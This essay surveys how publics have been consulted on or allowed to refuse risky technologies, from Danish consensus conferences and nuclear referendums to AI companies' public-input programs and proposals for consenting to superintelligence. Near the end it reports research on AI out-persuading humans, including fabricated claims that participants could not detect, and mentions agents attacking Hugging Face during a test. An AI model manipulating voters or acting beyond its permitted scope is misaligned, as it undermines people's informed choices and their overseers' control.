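The Board became a private foundation in June 2012 and has had to compete for work since. Østergaard refused it a fixed grant because that would have defeated the purpose of closing the Board. In 2022 it announced a merger with another Danish organization, DeltagerDanmark, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *Merger of organisations*. It now calls itself Democracy X. When the foundation started, it planned rules to keep its clients from influencing the results, but a client who expects an unwelcome answer can still choose not to order a panel.

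### Two panels that nobody in government had asked for

Britain held its first national consensus conference in 1994, on plant biotechnology. One of the government's research councils sponsored it through the Science Museum in London. The 16 panel members included a road sweeper, an airline pilot and a retired engineer, according to The Open University's *Consensus conferences*. The panel cautiously supported plant biotechnology, provided that the government regulated it properly and shops labelled the food. The conference cost £86,000 and generated 128 press reports, but had little visible effect on policy.

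The first American consensus conference, on "Telecommunications and the Future of Democracy", took place at Tufts University, near Boston, in April 1997 and cost about $64,000. Students found nine of the 15 panel members by telephoning about 1,000 random numbers. The organizers recruited the other six through posters and community groups to make the panel more varied in race, age and education. Six of the 15 had no experience with computers.

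The panel heard from sixteen experts, seven of them from companies. It then called for stronger online privacy protection, community involvement in telecommunications policy, and a share of high-tech companies' earnings for communities and nonprofits.

Guston and his graduate students interviewed 37 people about the conference several months later. None of them could name a law, regulation or budget that it had changed. The organizers had mainly wanted to find out whether the format would work in the United States. The panel members had avoided the questions then before Congress and the regulators, and several interviewees thought the report was too broad to use. Congress had also rewritten the telecommunications law the year before, and even a congressman's aide who had helped plan the conference and spoken at it thought the report came at the wrong time.

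The conference had much more effect on the panel members. Of the 14 whom the students interviewed, 12 said they understood the country's technological issues better or differently. All 14 had followed telecommunications since and said they would be very likely to join another panel. But only four felt more able to influence public decisions, and five were dissatisfied with the report. Some thought panels could restore trust in government only if the government acted on what they said. Guston concluded that it would be "a cruel hoax on the participants" to keep holding such panels without looking for ways to influence policy.

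One of the organizers was disappointed by the panel's judgment. He had learned from the experts that there was no evidence that computers in schools improved learning, but the panel still wanted every school connected. Guston points out that the panel may have heard the same evidence and applied different values to it. A parent might want her son to learn to use a computer because employers expect it, even if his grades stay the same. Similarly, experts on superintelligence may know best how likely a disaster is, but they have no special authority on whether a cure for cancer would be worth the risk.

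### Asking a whole country

A panel of 15 costs little, but it involves very few people. In 1981 the Dutch government began a much larger consultation, a national debate about energy policy in which the most contested question was whether to build more nuclear power plants. A steering committee under Maurits de Brauw, a former minister, held meetings all over the country and spent more than two years and tens of millions of guilders on the debate. Most participants opposed new plants. In 1985 the government decided to build at least two anyway, and it shelved the plan only after the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986.

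So opponents of nuclear power got what they had asked for, but only because of an accident in the Soviet Union.

The British government held a public debate called GM Nation? in 2002 and 2003 about genetically modified (GM) crops. It promised to consider the public's views alongside its experts' advice when deciding whether to allow commercial growing. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, the debate's official but independent evaluators, call it an unprecedented experiment for Britain and conclude that it was innovative but seriously flawed.

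Hagan reports in *Public debate or PR stunt?* that eleven of the government's own advisers called the £250,000 budget "derisory" and warned that the debate could look like a public relations exercise. The government later doubled the budget. The debate included over 600 meetings and more than 30,000 people.

Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against GM crops, said the public had overwhelmingly rejected them, according to a press release in GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003). The debate's official report was a little more measured. It found that people were uneasy about GM, grew more worried the more they engaged with the subject, and had little support for growing the crops soon.

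People who give up an evening to discuss GM crops aren't typical, however. As a check, the organizers set up ten smaller groups, mostly of people who weren't already involved in the issue. The Open University explains that each group met at the beginning and again at the end of the consultation. The evaluators also ran a separate survey, which suggested that outright opposition was less common than the debate had implied and that many people had mixed feelings. Despite these faults, Horlick-Jones and colleagues credit the debate with generating wide interest and thoughtful discussion.

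In March 2004 the government rejected GM beet and GM oilseed rape but approved one kind of GM maize in principle. It relied mainly on field trials that had measured how the crops affected wildlife. Bayer, the maize's developer, withdrew it within weeks, complaining about the conditions attached to the approval, and British farmers never grew it commercially. As in the Netherlands, opponents got most of what they wanted, but nobody can show that the debate was the reason. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) discuss such problems in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*.

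The two British exercises, held nine years apart, came to quite different conclusions. In between, Britons learned that they could catch a fatal brain disease from beef that ministers had called safe, and GM food reached the shops. The 1994 panel may have judged sensibly on what it knew. But if the government had treated the panel's cautious support as the country's consent, that consent would no longer have seemed valid by 2003.

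### Asking people in 38 countries

The Danish Board also coordinated a global consultation called World Wide Views on Global Warming. On September 26, 2009, ten weeks before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen, about 4,000 people in 38 countries, including the United States, China and Malawi, met in groups of roughly 100. All participants received the same information and voted on the same dozen questions. About nine in ten thought it urgent for governments to reach a deal in Copenhagen. The summit ended with a non-binding accord that the conference as a whole didn't adopt.

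The project shows that people under very different governments can be asked the same question on the same day, and that a Malawian farmer's vote can count as much as an American's. But the participants mostly chose between answers that the organizers had written, whereas a Danish panel writes its own questions and report. A group of 100 is also far too small to represent a country the size of India. No government had promised to use the results.

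### NASA and the asteroids

Of the American panels, NASA's probably came closest to influencing a decision. In 2014 the agency was planning to bring an asteroid, or a piece of one, into orbit around the moon for astronauts to visit. Option A was for a robotic spacecraft to capture an asteroid about 10 meters across. Option B was for it to pick up a boulder from the surface of a much larger one. NASA invited ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and think tanks, to ask the public which was better.

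*How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (Farooque and Kessler, 2023) describes the project from both sides, since Farooque coordinated ECAST and Kessler worked at NASA. ECAST offered to run a pilot for under $200,000. It recruited a mix of people in Phoenix and Boston, paid them $100 each and tried to exclude anyone with ties to the space business. The organizers planned for 80 people in Phoenix, and 98 came. Including the Boston forum and a week of online discussion, more than 250 people took part, according to *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative*, by CSPO, the Arizona State University center that leads the ECAST network.

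Participants in the two cities preferred Option B by three to one, chiefly because NASA would learn more from it about protecting the Earth from asteroids. The forums weren't part of the formal criteria for the decision, but NASA's leaders asked for a summary of them before choosing B in 2015. Lindley Johnson, the agency's planetary defense officer, had expected the public to pick B. He said that public support may have pushed the agency "over the threshold", though it wasn't the deciding factor.

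The forums also discussed who should be in charge of defending the planet. Sue Hakala, a participant in Phoenix, recalled that every table opposed giving the job to a private company, because participants thought a company would put a price on saving the Earth. Farooque says that support moved toward an international partnership led by NASA once people had worked through what an impact would do. The participants were residents of two American cities discussing asteroids, so their answers are weak evidence of how the world would want to control AI. But very few laypeople have ever spent a day considering who should control a technology that everyone's survival might depend on.

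The Trump administration canceled the mission in 2017, and NASA hasn't held another forum of this kind. Kessler thinks the first one happened only because his program had money, support from the top and a mandate to try unusual things. Other federal agencies have since paid for larger exercises, but Farooque says the agencies haven't used them to make decisions.

### Why so few panels changed anything

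Nobody can say how often panels change decisions, because there are few evaluations, as Rowe et al. (2008) complain in *Analysis of a normative framework*. The clearest successes are Danish. A public body with ties to parliament convened the Danish panels, often when parliament was about to decide something, and most other panels lacked this advantage. NASA's forums had a similar one, since the agency needed to choose between two options within months. The Boston panel had no client with a decision to make, and in the Dutch debate the client wasn't prepared to accept the answer to the question it had asked.

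A panel that sticks to questions already on a legislature's agenda is more likely to have an effect, but it gives up some of its freedom. The Boston panel used that freedom and produced a report that nobody needed. If congressional staff had written its questions, the panel might have changed a regulation, but it could not have asked whether Congress was discussing the right subject.

### Do panels give cover to decisions already taken?

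Critics worry more about the panels that governments cite than the ones they ignore, because a minister who has already decided can hold a consultation and then announce that the public has had its say. Organizers can also steer the result, since they choose the subject and usually the experts. In Boston, six of the 12 steering committee members also testified as experts. Wallace, in *The issue of framing and consensus conferences*, warns about the limits of consensus conferences as a form of citizen participation.

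NASA's forums are an example of the problem. When ECAST drafted some broad questions about the asteroid program, NASA's managers took them as an attack on the mission, which was already controversial among scientists. Kessler's team then kept to questions about how to capture an asteroid and left out why NASA should do it. Participants could choose between options A and B, but they couldn't choose to drop the mission. Lovely makes the same complaint about Anthropic's consultation on Claude's constitution.

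Another objection is that the participants may not represent the public. Scheufele (2011), in *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?*, doubts that public meetings are the best way to bring the public into science policy. The Boston organizers admitted that their recruits were probably more civic-minded than most people, and one scholar Guston cites calls representativeness the "Achilles' heel" of consensus conferences.

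The organizers have a reasonable reply. Kessler says his team was determined not to use the forums to sell the mission. Lay participants don't always say what their sponsors want to hear, and ministers who wanted political cover for GM crops would have been foolish to hold a debate that made the opposition so visible. The Dutch government would have had an easier time in 1985 if it had not consulted the public about nuclear power. Organizers also generally claim only to inform elected politicians, who still have to decide. Joss regards participatory assessment as a kind of policy analysis, not a way of making decisions, and Sclove says consensus conferences were never meant to change policy directly, although some have.

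That is a good defense of panels as advice, but it also means they can't supply consent. The Dutch said no and their government went ahead, so a yes would not have meant much as permission. Suppose OpenAI convened a hundred well-chosen citizens to discuss how it should introduce superintelligence, and they wrote a thoughtful report. The company could fairly say it had consulted the public, but not that the public had agreed, because the hundred people had no power to refuse and nobody had given them the right to answer for everyone else.

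## Has a public ever been given the power to refuse a risky technology?

Yes, the public has been given this power several times, though nearly always over a single plant, site or product. In these cases people could refuse outright, or the officials and scientists in charge had promised to take their answer seriously, whereas a consensus conference can only advise. The public agreed about as often as it refused.

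### Three countries that voted

In the 1970s Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna, but couldn't decide whether to switch it on. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky wanted to, and his Social Democrats had a majority in parliament. But they didn't want to take the responsibility alone, according to Forum Politische Bildung's *Volksabstimmung Zwentendorf* (1998), and the opposition People's Party wouldn't share it. So Kreisky called the first national referendum under Austria's constitution. It asked voters to approve a law allowing nuclear power, starting with Zwentendorf.

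On November 5, 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant. On a turnout of 64%, 50.5% voted no, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky accepted the result, although the plant was complete, and within six weeks parliament had banned nuclear fission as a source of electricity. *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, by the Vienna history museum hdgö, adds that Kreisky and his successors later explored starting the plant anyway. They gave up after Chernobyl, and it has never run.

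The question was clear, but the voters' reasons were less so. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which made People's Party members campaign harder for a no. If 15,000 people who would otherwise have voted yes voted no to get rid of him, his hint changed the result. He stayed on after losing and led his party to its best result ever in 1979.

On March 23, 1980, a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power. According to the *Referendum study 1980*, everyone who could vote in local elections could take part, including many foreign residents. The vote was only advisory, but the parties in parliament had promised to follow it.

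Parliament wrote the three options in Sweden's 1980 nuclear power referendum, and none of them kept nuclear power permanently. Line 1 would close the plants at the end of their lifetimes, Line 2 would do the same with some provisos, and Line 3 would stop construction and close every plant by 1990 (Kireev, *Sweden. Nuclear Power Referendum 1980*). In a leaflet, the Line 2 campaign promised a sensible phase-out that protected jobs, after another 20 to 25 years of use (Linje 2, 1980). Line 2 won 39.1% of the vote, Line 3 38.7% and Line 1 18.9%, while the other 3.3% of voters left their ballots blank (Statistics Sweden, 1980).

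Lines 1 and 2 also let Sweden finish the reactors it was building, raising the total from six to twelve. The result could therefore be read as 97% of voters rejecting nuclear power or as 58% voting to double it. Parliament then set 2010 as the deadline for closing the reactors. In 2009 the government agreed to let companies replace old reactors, which no option on the ballot had offered, and six reactors are still running. Because it is unclear what the voters decided, it is hard to say how far Sweden obeyed them.

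Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures. The amendment becomes binding if a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons (the Swiss states) approve it. In June 1998 the Swiss voted on a proposal to ban both research on genetically modified animals and patents on modified organisms. Scientists and drug companies campaigned hard against the ban, and 67% of voters rejected it. In November 2005 another initiative proposed a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. The government opposed it, but 56% of voters and every canton approved, and the moratorium took effect.

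The same electorate therefore allowed one use of genetic engineering and refused another, which looks quite sensible. The proposed 1998 ban would have hurt medical research and one of the country's biggest industries. The moratorium cost farmers very little, because none of them were growing modified crops commercially, and it did not restrict research or imports.

### A city and its universities

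By the mid-1970s scientists could splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. When Harvard planned a special laboratory for this recombinant DNA research, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two crowded hearings. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that on July 7, 1976, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the riskier experiments. The council also set up a review board.

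In a 1976 letter to the Cambridge city council, the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen the board's members. He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists were the ones disagreeing and he doubted he could find any who hadn't already made up their minds. He picked residents instead, including a nun, a former mayor, a structural engineer and a nurse. According to Cambridge Day, none of those who served had done biological research, and they ran the board like a jury.

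The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. The board unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. It could only advise the council, which had the power to decide and adopted nearly all the recommendations by 9 votes to 0 on February 7, 1977. The moratorium had lasted seven months.

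The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to check whether their altered organisms resisted common antibiotics and to monitor whether any survived in the workers' intestines. Each university's safety committee had to include a community member with no ties to the university. A laboratory that broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close it. The council banned the most hazardous class of experiments.

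Harvard's friction with the city made it want Washington to set the rules, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, but Congress never passed a law. Scientists could also leave town for an experiment. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took his team to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England to work with human insulin genes, because the work required a level of containment that Cambridge didn't allow.

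Of all these cases, Cambridge comes closest to what advocates of public consent want for superintelligence. The work stopped, laypeople learned about it, and elected officials then allowed it under conditions they could enforce. But the board was asked to judge only the danger to public health within the city, not whether scientists anywhere should be splicing DNA.

### The people next door

Finland gives host communities a legal veto over nuclear facilities. Under its Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, the government may not approve one unless the host municipality's council is in favor. In 1999 Posiva, a company owned by the country's nuclear power producers, applied to bury spent fuel hundreds of meters down in the bedrock at Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki. It asked the government to declare the repository "in the overall interest of society".

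Posiva delivered a report on the project to every household in Eurajoki and the neighboring municipalities, according to the Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2001). The neighboring municipalities could comment, but only Eurajoki could refuse. Its council approved the project by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000. The government approved it that December, and parliament ratified the decision in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Finland approves world's first waste site*.

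*Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance* (Kojo 2008) uses the minutes of private talks to describe the bargaining behind the council's vote, in a case that studies tend to present as a smooth success. Eurajoki already had a nuclear power station, whose owner, TVO, had paid about a third of the municipality's taxes in the 1980s. The council voted in 1993 to keep its policy against burying nuclear waste there, but dropped it a year later, when some councilors feared that the repository and its taxes would go to the municipality next door. In two years of negotiation, the council won help with an ice stadium and a €6.9 million loan for a new home for elderly people, to be repaid from the rent on a mansion it leased to Posiva. The council's draft request to the state for higher taxes on the repository mentioned the increased safety risks, but the companies objected and the final version left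 the risks out.

Kojo concludes that, in practice, a few leading local politicians held the council's veto. Eurajoki's consent was still real, since the council could have refused and the law would then have stopped the project. But a community that gets a third of its taxes from a company doesn't bargain with it as an equal, and a government that came to depend on AI companies for revenue would be in a similar position.

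People sometimes use this kind of veto, and companies obey it. Voters in two small municipalities in northern Sweden, Storuman in 1995 and Malå in 1997, refused to let the country's nuclear waste company study their bedrock, and the company left. It eventually chose Östhammar, which already hosted reactors and agreed to host the waste repository before the government had formally asked. MKG, a group that scrutinizes the waste program, objected in *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* that scientists were still disputing whether the copper canisters would last.

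The veto is less secure where the national government can override it. Kojo reports doubts about whether Sweden's municipal veto would survive a real conflict with the state. Nevada's governor vetoed a repository at Yucca Mountain in April 2002, and Congress overrode him in July.

In Florida, neighbors and the wider community voted differently on a proposed release of genetically modified mosquitoes. Oxitec, a British company, wanted to release the males in Key Haven, a suburb of Key West. Their offspring would die young, shrinking the population of a species that carries Zika. The Food and Drug Administration cleared the trial in August 2016, but many residents objected, so the local mosquito control district held two nonbinding votes, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Genetically Modified Mosquitoes*.

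In November Key Haven voted 419 to 224 against holding a mosquito trial there, while Monroe County, which covers the Florida Keys, voted 23,218 to 16,912 in favor, according to Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*. The decision belonged to a five-member elected board, with three seats up for election the same day. Most members had said they would respect the will of the voters, as Cayman Compass reports, but the two votes conflicted. The chairman, Phil Goodman, told KFF Health News (2016) that he expected the board to go ahead at another site, and the board approved a contract with Oxitec by 3 votes to 2.

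Oxitec released its first mosquitoes in the Keys in 2021, on other islands, so Key Haven's refusal kept the trial out of that community but did not stop it. The company had also switched to a newer strain by then, and nobody held another vote.

### A refusal without a vote

The Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and northwestern Russia, helped to stop a Harvard experiment although they had no legal veto and held no ballot. The research team, the Keutsch Group, wanted to study stratospheric aerosol injection, the spraying of reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It planned to start in June 2021 with a balloon flight from Kiruna, in the Swedish Arctic, that would test its equipment without releasing anything. The group had asked an independent committee to review the plan and promised not to fly without the committee's approval.

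The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* argued that the technology risked catastrophic consequences and complained that nobody had consulted the Sámi or Swedish society. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, then called off the flight "in agreement with Harvard", according to The Harvard Crimson's *SEAS Sun-Blocking Test Flight Postponed* (2021). The project's advisory committee recommended suspending test flights in Sweden until it had consulted the public there, including Indigenous people. Harvard canceled the whole project in March 2024.

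The flight was nearly harmless. The team pointed out that others had launched more than 300 stratospheric balloons in 2019 alone. The Saami Council objected to what the flight would lead to, and wanted no such experiment in Sweden "or elsewhere", according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Sign the Saami Council's petition to stop Harvard's SCoPEx experiment*. People who want to stop research into superintelligence before anyone has built a dangerous system make the same kind of objection.

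This can hardly be called a public decision, since the council never polled the Sámi and couldn't speak for other Swedes. Harvard gave way partly because it had voluntarily set up a committee that could tell it to wait, and partly because it cared about its reputation. In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American startup, released balloons containing sulfur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone. The amounts were tiny, and Mexico responded by announcing a ban. Because opponents could refuse only by protesting, they had stopped Harvard's careful researchers but did not stop a careless startup from going ahead.

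### How far the comparison with superintelligence goes

Sweden's electorate was the largest of these, with 4.8 million people voting, or about one for every 1,700 people alive today. The voters were mostly the people who would have lived with the danger. A national vote on superintelligence would be more like Monroe County approving a trial in Key Haven, because the voters would be deciding on a risk to the rest of the world.

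Nearly all of these decisions could also be reversed. Austria kept its plant ready for years in case voters changed their minds, and if they had voted yes, a later government could have shut it down. Finland's approval covered only the next stage, and Posiva still needed a construction license and then an operating license. Posiva also said the buried fuel could be brought back to the surface. A public could approve superintelligence in stages too, but only up to the point of no return, so a margin as thin as Zwentendorf's shouldn't be enough to approve it.

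These cases differ most from superintelligence in what people give up by refusing and what refusing achieves. Austrians who voted no could still import electricity, and their utilities built a coal-fired station nearby. The Swiss could eat imported food while farmers in America tried out modified crops. A permanent ban in Cambridge would have kept its scientists from some discoveries, but residents would still have gotten the medicines. In each case, people who refused avoided most of the risk and gave up few of the benefits, because others continued with the technology elsewhere.

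A country that refused superintelligence on its own would give up benefits and still bear the risk. A refusal that bound every builder would remove the risk, but then no country would develop cures that the others could import. No public in these cases gave up that much by refusing, so their refusals are weak evidence that people would refuse superintelligence. This year's votes against data centers are also weak evidence, since the companies can build in another state.

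On the other hand, few companies are close to building superintelligence, and the US and Chinese governments could together hold back nearly all of them. By contrast, any competent biology department could splice DNA by the late 1970s.

Voters would also need a question they could answer. Austrians voted on whether to switch on a plant that was already built, and Eurajoki's council knew the site and the maximum tonnage of fuel. Nobody can describe a superintelligence in that much detail before it exists, and companies would argue about whether a given system counted as one. The Swedish ballot shows how much the result depends on who writes the options. If a government offered only "build it now" and "build it after five more years of safety research", it could claim that everyone had voted to build it.

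## What would a procedure for public consent to superintelligence look like?

Somebody would have to write the question, count the answers and make the developers abide by the result. Nobody has done any of this for superintelligence, but companies and governments have been consulting ordinary people about AI since at least 2023.

### What companies and governments have tried

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide how AI systems should behave. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) described the program as a step toward democratic oversight of superintelligence. Each team had to involve at least 500 people, but the results did not bind OpenAI. The company suggested questions such as when chatbots should give medical advice and how they should describe the views of public figures, and it encouraged teams to pick questions that need more than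 a yes or no answer.

OpenAI then set up a team to build public input into its models. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the follow-up, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot replies. About 80% of the time, their rankings matched those of an AI model applying OpenAI's existing rules. Researchers turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, and after an internal review the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Landemore, who advised the 2023 program, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done.

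In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). People could vote on proposed rules or add their own. Anthropic trained a research model on the results and used one of the public's rules in a model it released (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, *Democratic AI is Possible*, 2025). But a small team, with help from Claude and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026.

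Meta's Community Forums drew more people, with nearly 6,500 from 32 countries meeting in small online groups in 2022 to discuss harassment in the company's virtual-reality world. More than 1,000 people took part in each of two later forums, on topics such as what data chatbots may keep and how open they should be with their users. Rose, who worked at Meta at the time, says the program has grown into a consortium of several companies.

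The Collective Intelligence Project has also run Global Dialogues since 2024, a series of online consultations, each with around 1,000 people from dozens of countries. Governments have tried smaller panels. When Belgium held the presidency of the EU's Council in 2024, it chose 60 people by lot and brought them together for three weekends to advise on Europe's approach to AI. Nobody had promised to follow the advice from either exercise.

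None of these consultations let people decide whether anyone should build superintelligence, and the companies didn't raise the question. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* therefore fairly complains that companies ask people how to adjust AI but not whether it should exist. OpenAI had a practical reason for its choice of questions, because it could test an answer about chatbot behavior by changing a chatbot but could hardly have tested an answer about whether to build superintelligence in the same way.

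### How much power the public had

Ovadya and colleagues devised a scale for how much power an organization has handed to a democratic process. They borrowed the idea from the levels engineers use to describe self-driving cars. The examples in this table apply their scale to superintelligence.

| Level | What the public's answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because nobody asks | A company's board approves a training run |
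| 1 | Informs the decision | The board reads a citizens' report, then decides |
| 2 | Takes effect unless the authority vetoes it under rules set in advance | Citizens refuse, and the board may override them only on grounds it has already published |
| 3 | Binds the authority | Citizens refuse, and the run doesn't happen |
| 4 | Binds the authority, and a set event triggers the process | No run above a certain size may start before a public vote |
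| 5 | Also governs the process itself | Citizens can change the trigger, the question or the majority required |

Ovadya and colleagues put the Anthropic experiment and Meta's forums at level 1. OpenAI's follow-up and the Belgian panel belong there too, since the organizers were free to ignore the answers. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether individual posts may stay up, reaches level 4, but Meta did not design it to represent the public.

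Consent to superintelligence would need at least level 3, where the public can refuse, because people who can't refuse haven't consented. At level 3, a developer could still choose when to ask, and it might wait until just after it had announced a medical cure. Level 4 removes that choice by making the vote automatic. However, Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving a bad process more power can bind everyone to a bad decision.

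They also think the moral case for handing over power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to make asking them worthwhile. Superintelligence meets all three conditions. Their own examples include the safety standards a model must meet before release and whether AI agents may replace human workers, but not whether to build superintelligence.

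### Proposals from 2026

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans chosen by lot for two-year terms. After three months of briefings, the council would select three constitutions for AI models from a pool submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. The federal government would buy only models trained to follow one of the three, but companies willing to give up federal contracts could ignore the council.

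The council would have real power over what the government buys, because its choice would be binding. But a company could meet the council's requirements by building superintelligence under one of the approved constitutions, and the council could not tell it to wait.

Rose wants the public to set values and priorities and experts to work out how to implement them. He cites Taiwan, where trust in the government increased from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after it adopted new ways of consulting citizens. But a different party won power in 2016, and Taiwan's early handling of COVID-19 was widely admired, so consultation can't explain the whole increase.

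The essay *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes that assemblies decide how much risk a society will bear, set limits on emergency action in advance, and later review whether institutions behaved legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical failures.

Landemore's proposed worldwide consultation through chatbots could produce a first draft of a global constitution for AI within months. She points out that Anthropic used an AI to interview nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week in 2025. Countries that rejected the final text might lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies, which would give her plan more force than most consultations have.

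Landemore would have AI models combine people's answers into a text. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that language models should stay out of formal democratic decisions, though they can help people find information and hold leaders to account. People who disagree deeply need a procedure that they can see is fair. A voter who loses can check the count, but she can't check why a model left her objection out of its summary. Landemore recognizes this problem and would have people discuss the draft and replace it where necessary.

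*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a September essay by Landemore (2026) with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity and be independent of companies and governments. It compares the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each hunter prefers the stag but will chase a hare if he expects the others to leave. On this view, the United States and China would both rather slow down together than race, so they mainly need assurance that the other will do the same. Inspectors can provide some of it, and the rest has to come from a witness all sides trust.

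This works only if the American and Chinese governments would both rather slow down together than win the race. If either would rather win, reassurance from a witness would not get it to stop, and the two would need a binding agreement with penalties.

Other campaigners want to attach citizens' deliberation to existing institutions. Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organizers were already setting up a global citizens' assembly that would start with climate change. In July 2026, the campaign Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for including citizens in the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

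### Information and real alternatives

A person's consent is valid only if she understands what she is agreeing to, has a real alternative, decides without manipulation, and can change her mind. A procedure for public consent has to meet the same conditions.

Voters would need to see the developers' estimates of the danger, the estimates of outsiders who disagree, and a plain account of who would control the system and its profits, all in languages they speak. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a participating team in the Philippines found that speech-recognition software struggled with Tagalog and other local languages. Several teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, so a vote held through an app would probably lean toward approval.

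The reliability of a large public vote depends on how well each voter judges and how independent the voters are. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses the hope that a large enough electorate would get the answer right, in connection with what values AI should have. That hope rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose each voter has a 55% chance of judging correctly whether a system is controllable, independently of the others. A majority of 1,001 voters would then be right about 99.9% of the time. At 45%, the majority would be wrong about 99.9% of the time. Voters who all rely on the same company's briefing aren't independent, so a thousand of them may be little more reliable than one.

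That is a good reason to ask the public what risk it will accept, and for what benefits, rather than whether a system is safe. An assembly might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction in return for cures for most diseases. LeCun and Hubinger would still disagree about whether a particular system met that limit, so the assembly would have to decide beforehand whose estimate counts. For example, it could use the highest estimate from a panel of experts that the developers didn't choose.

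Voters have a real alternative only if the ballot includes "no" and "not yet", along with options such as specialized AI for medicine without superintelligence. If no option wins, nobody should build superintelligence. A refusal also has to be able to prevent or delay superintelligence. Americans who expect China to build it regardless of how they vote are choosing between an American superintelligence and a Chinese one, and a yes given in that position is closer to submission than to consent. So before the vote, the countries that host developers would have to agree to wait.

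### Can people consent if AI can talk them into it?

In June 2026, researchers at Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute published evidence that AI can already persuade people in writing better than expert humans can (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). They ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again.

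The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, who had chosen the topics and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Having the same AI coach the debaters didn't close the gap. In another experiment, compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person out of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised about 21 pence more.

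The AI seems to have won mainly by producing more claims. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its advantage over the coached debaters vanished. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

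A company that wanted permission to build superintelligence could use its own model to campaign for it, and wouldn't need to do so openly. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can decide which positions their models argue for.

In a follow-up five to ten months after the conversations, though, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants were also paid volunteers whose conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign that much attention.

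These results suggest that developers should not be allowed to use their models to campaign, and that chatbots should answer questions about the vote briefly, with an independent body checking their answers. Two votes held a year apart would be better than one, because an opinion that lasts a year is less likely to be the product of a single conversation. This would also help with ordinary changes of mind, since several of OpenAI's teams found that views shifted from day to day. But people who talk to a chatbot every day might hear the same case for the whole year. And no such rules would be enough if companies built the super-persuader that Bostrom and colleagues describe, so the vote has to come before then.

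### Consent in stages

A patient can withdraw consent to an operation until the anesthetic takes effect. A vote to switch off a superintelligence might achieve nothing after its launch, so people must be able to withdraw their consent before then.

A procedure could ask the public for approval in stages. People might first allow a company to train a system up to a certain level of ability in isolation, then allow outside testing, then limited use. Each approval would expire unless the public renewed it. Ovadya and colleagues similarly suggest that a binding decision could last for two years, or until a model passes a particular test. In one project that OpenAI funded, an average of 85% of participants also supported a clause saying that people should update the policy regularly as AI's abilities change.

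Voting in stages also has weaknesses, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test rather than after a release, so a public that voted only before release might vote too late. The votes would have to start before training.

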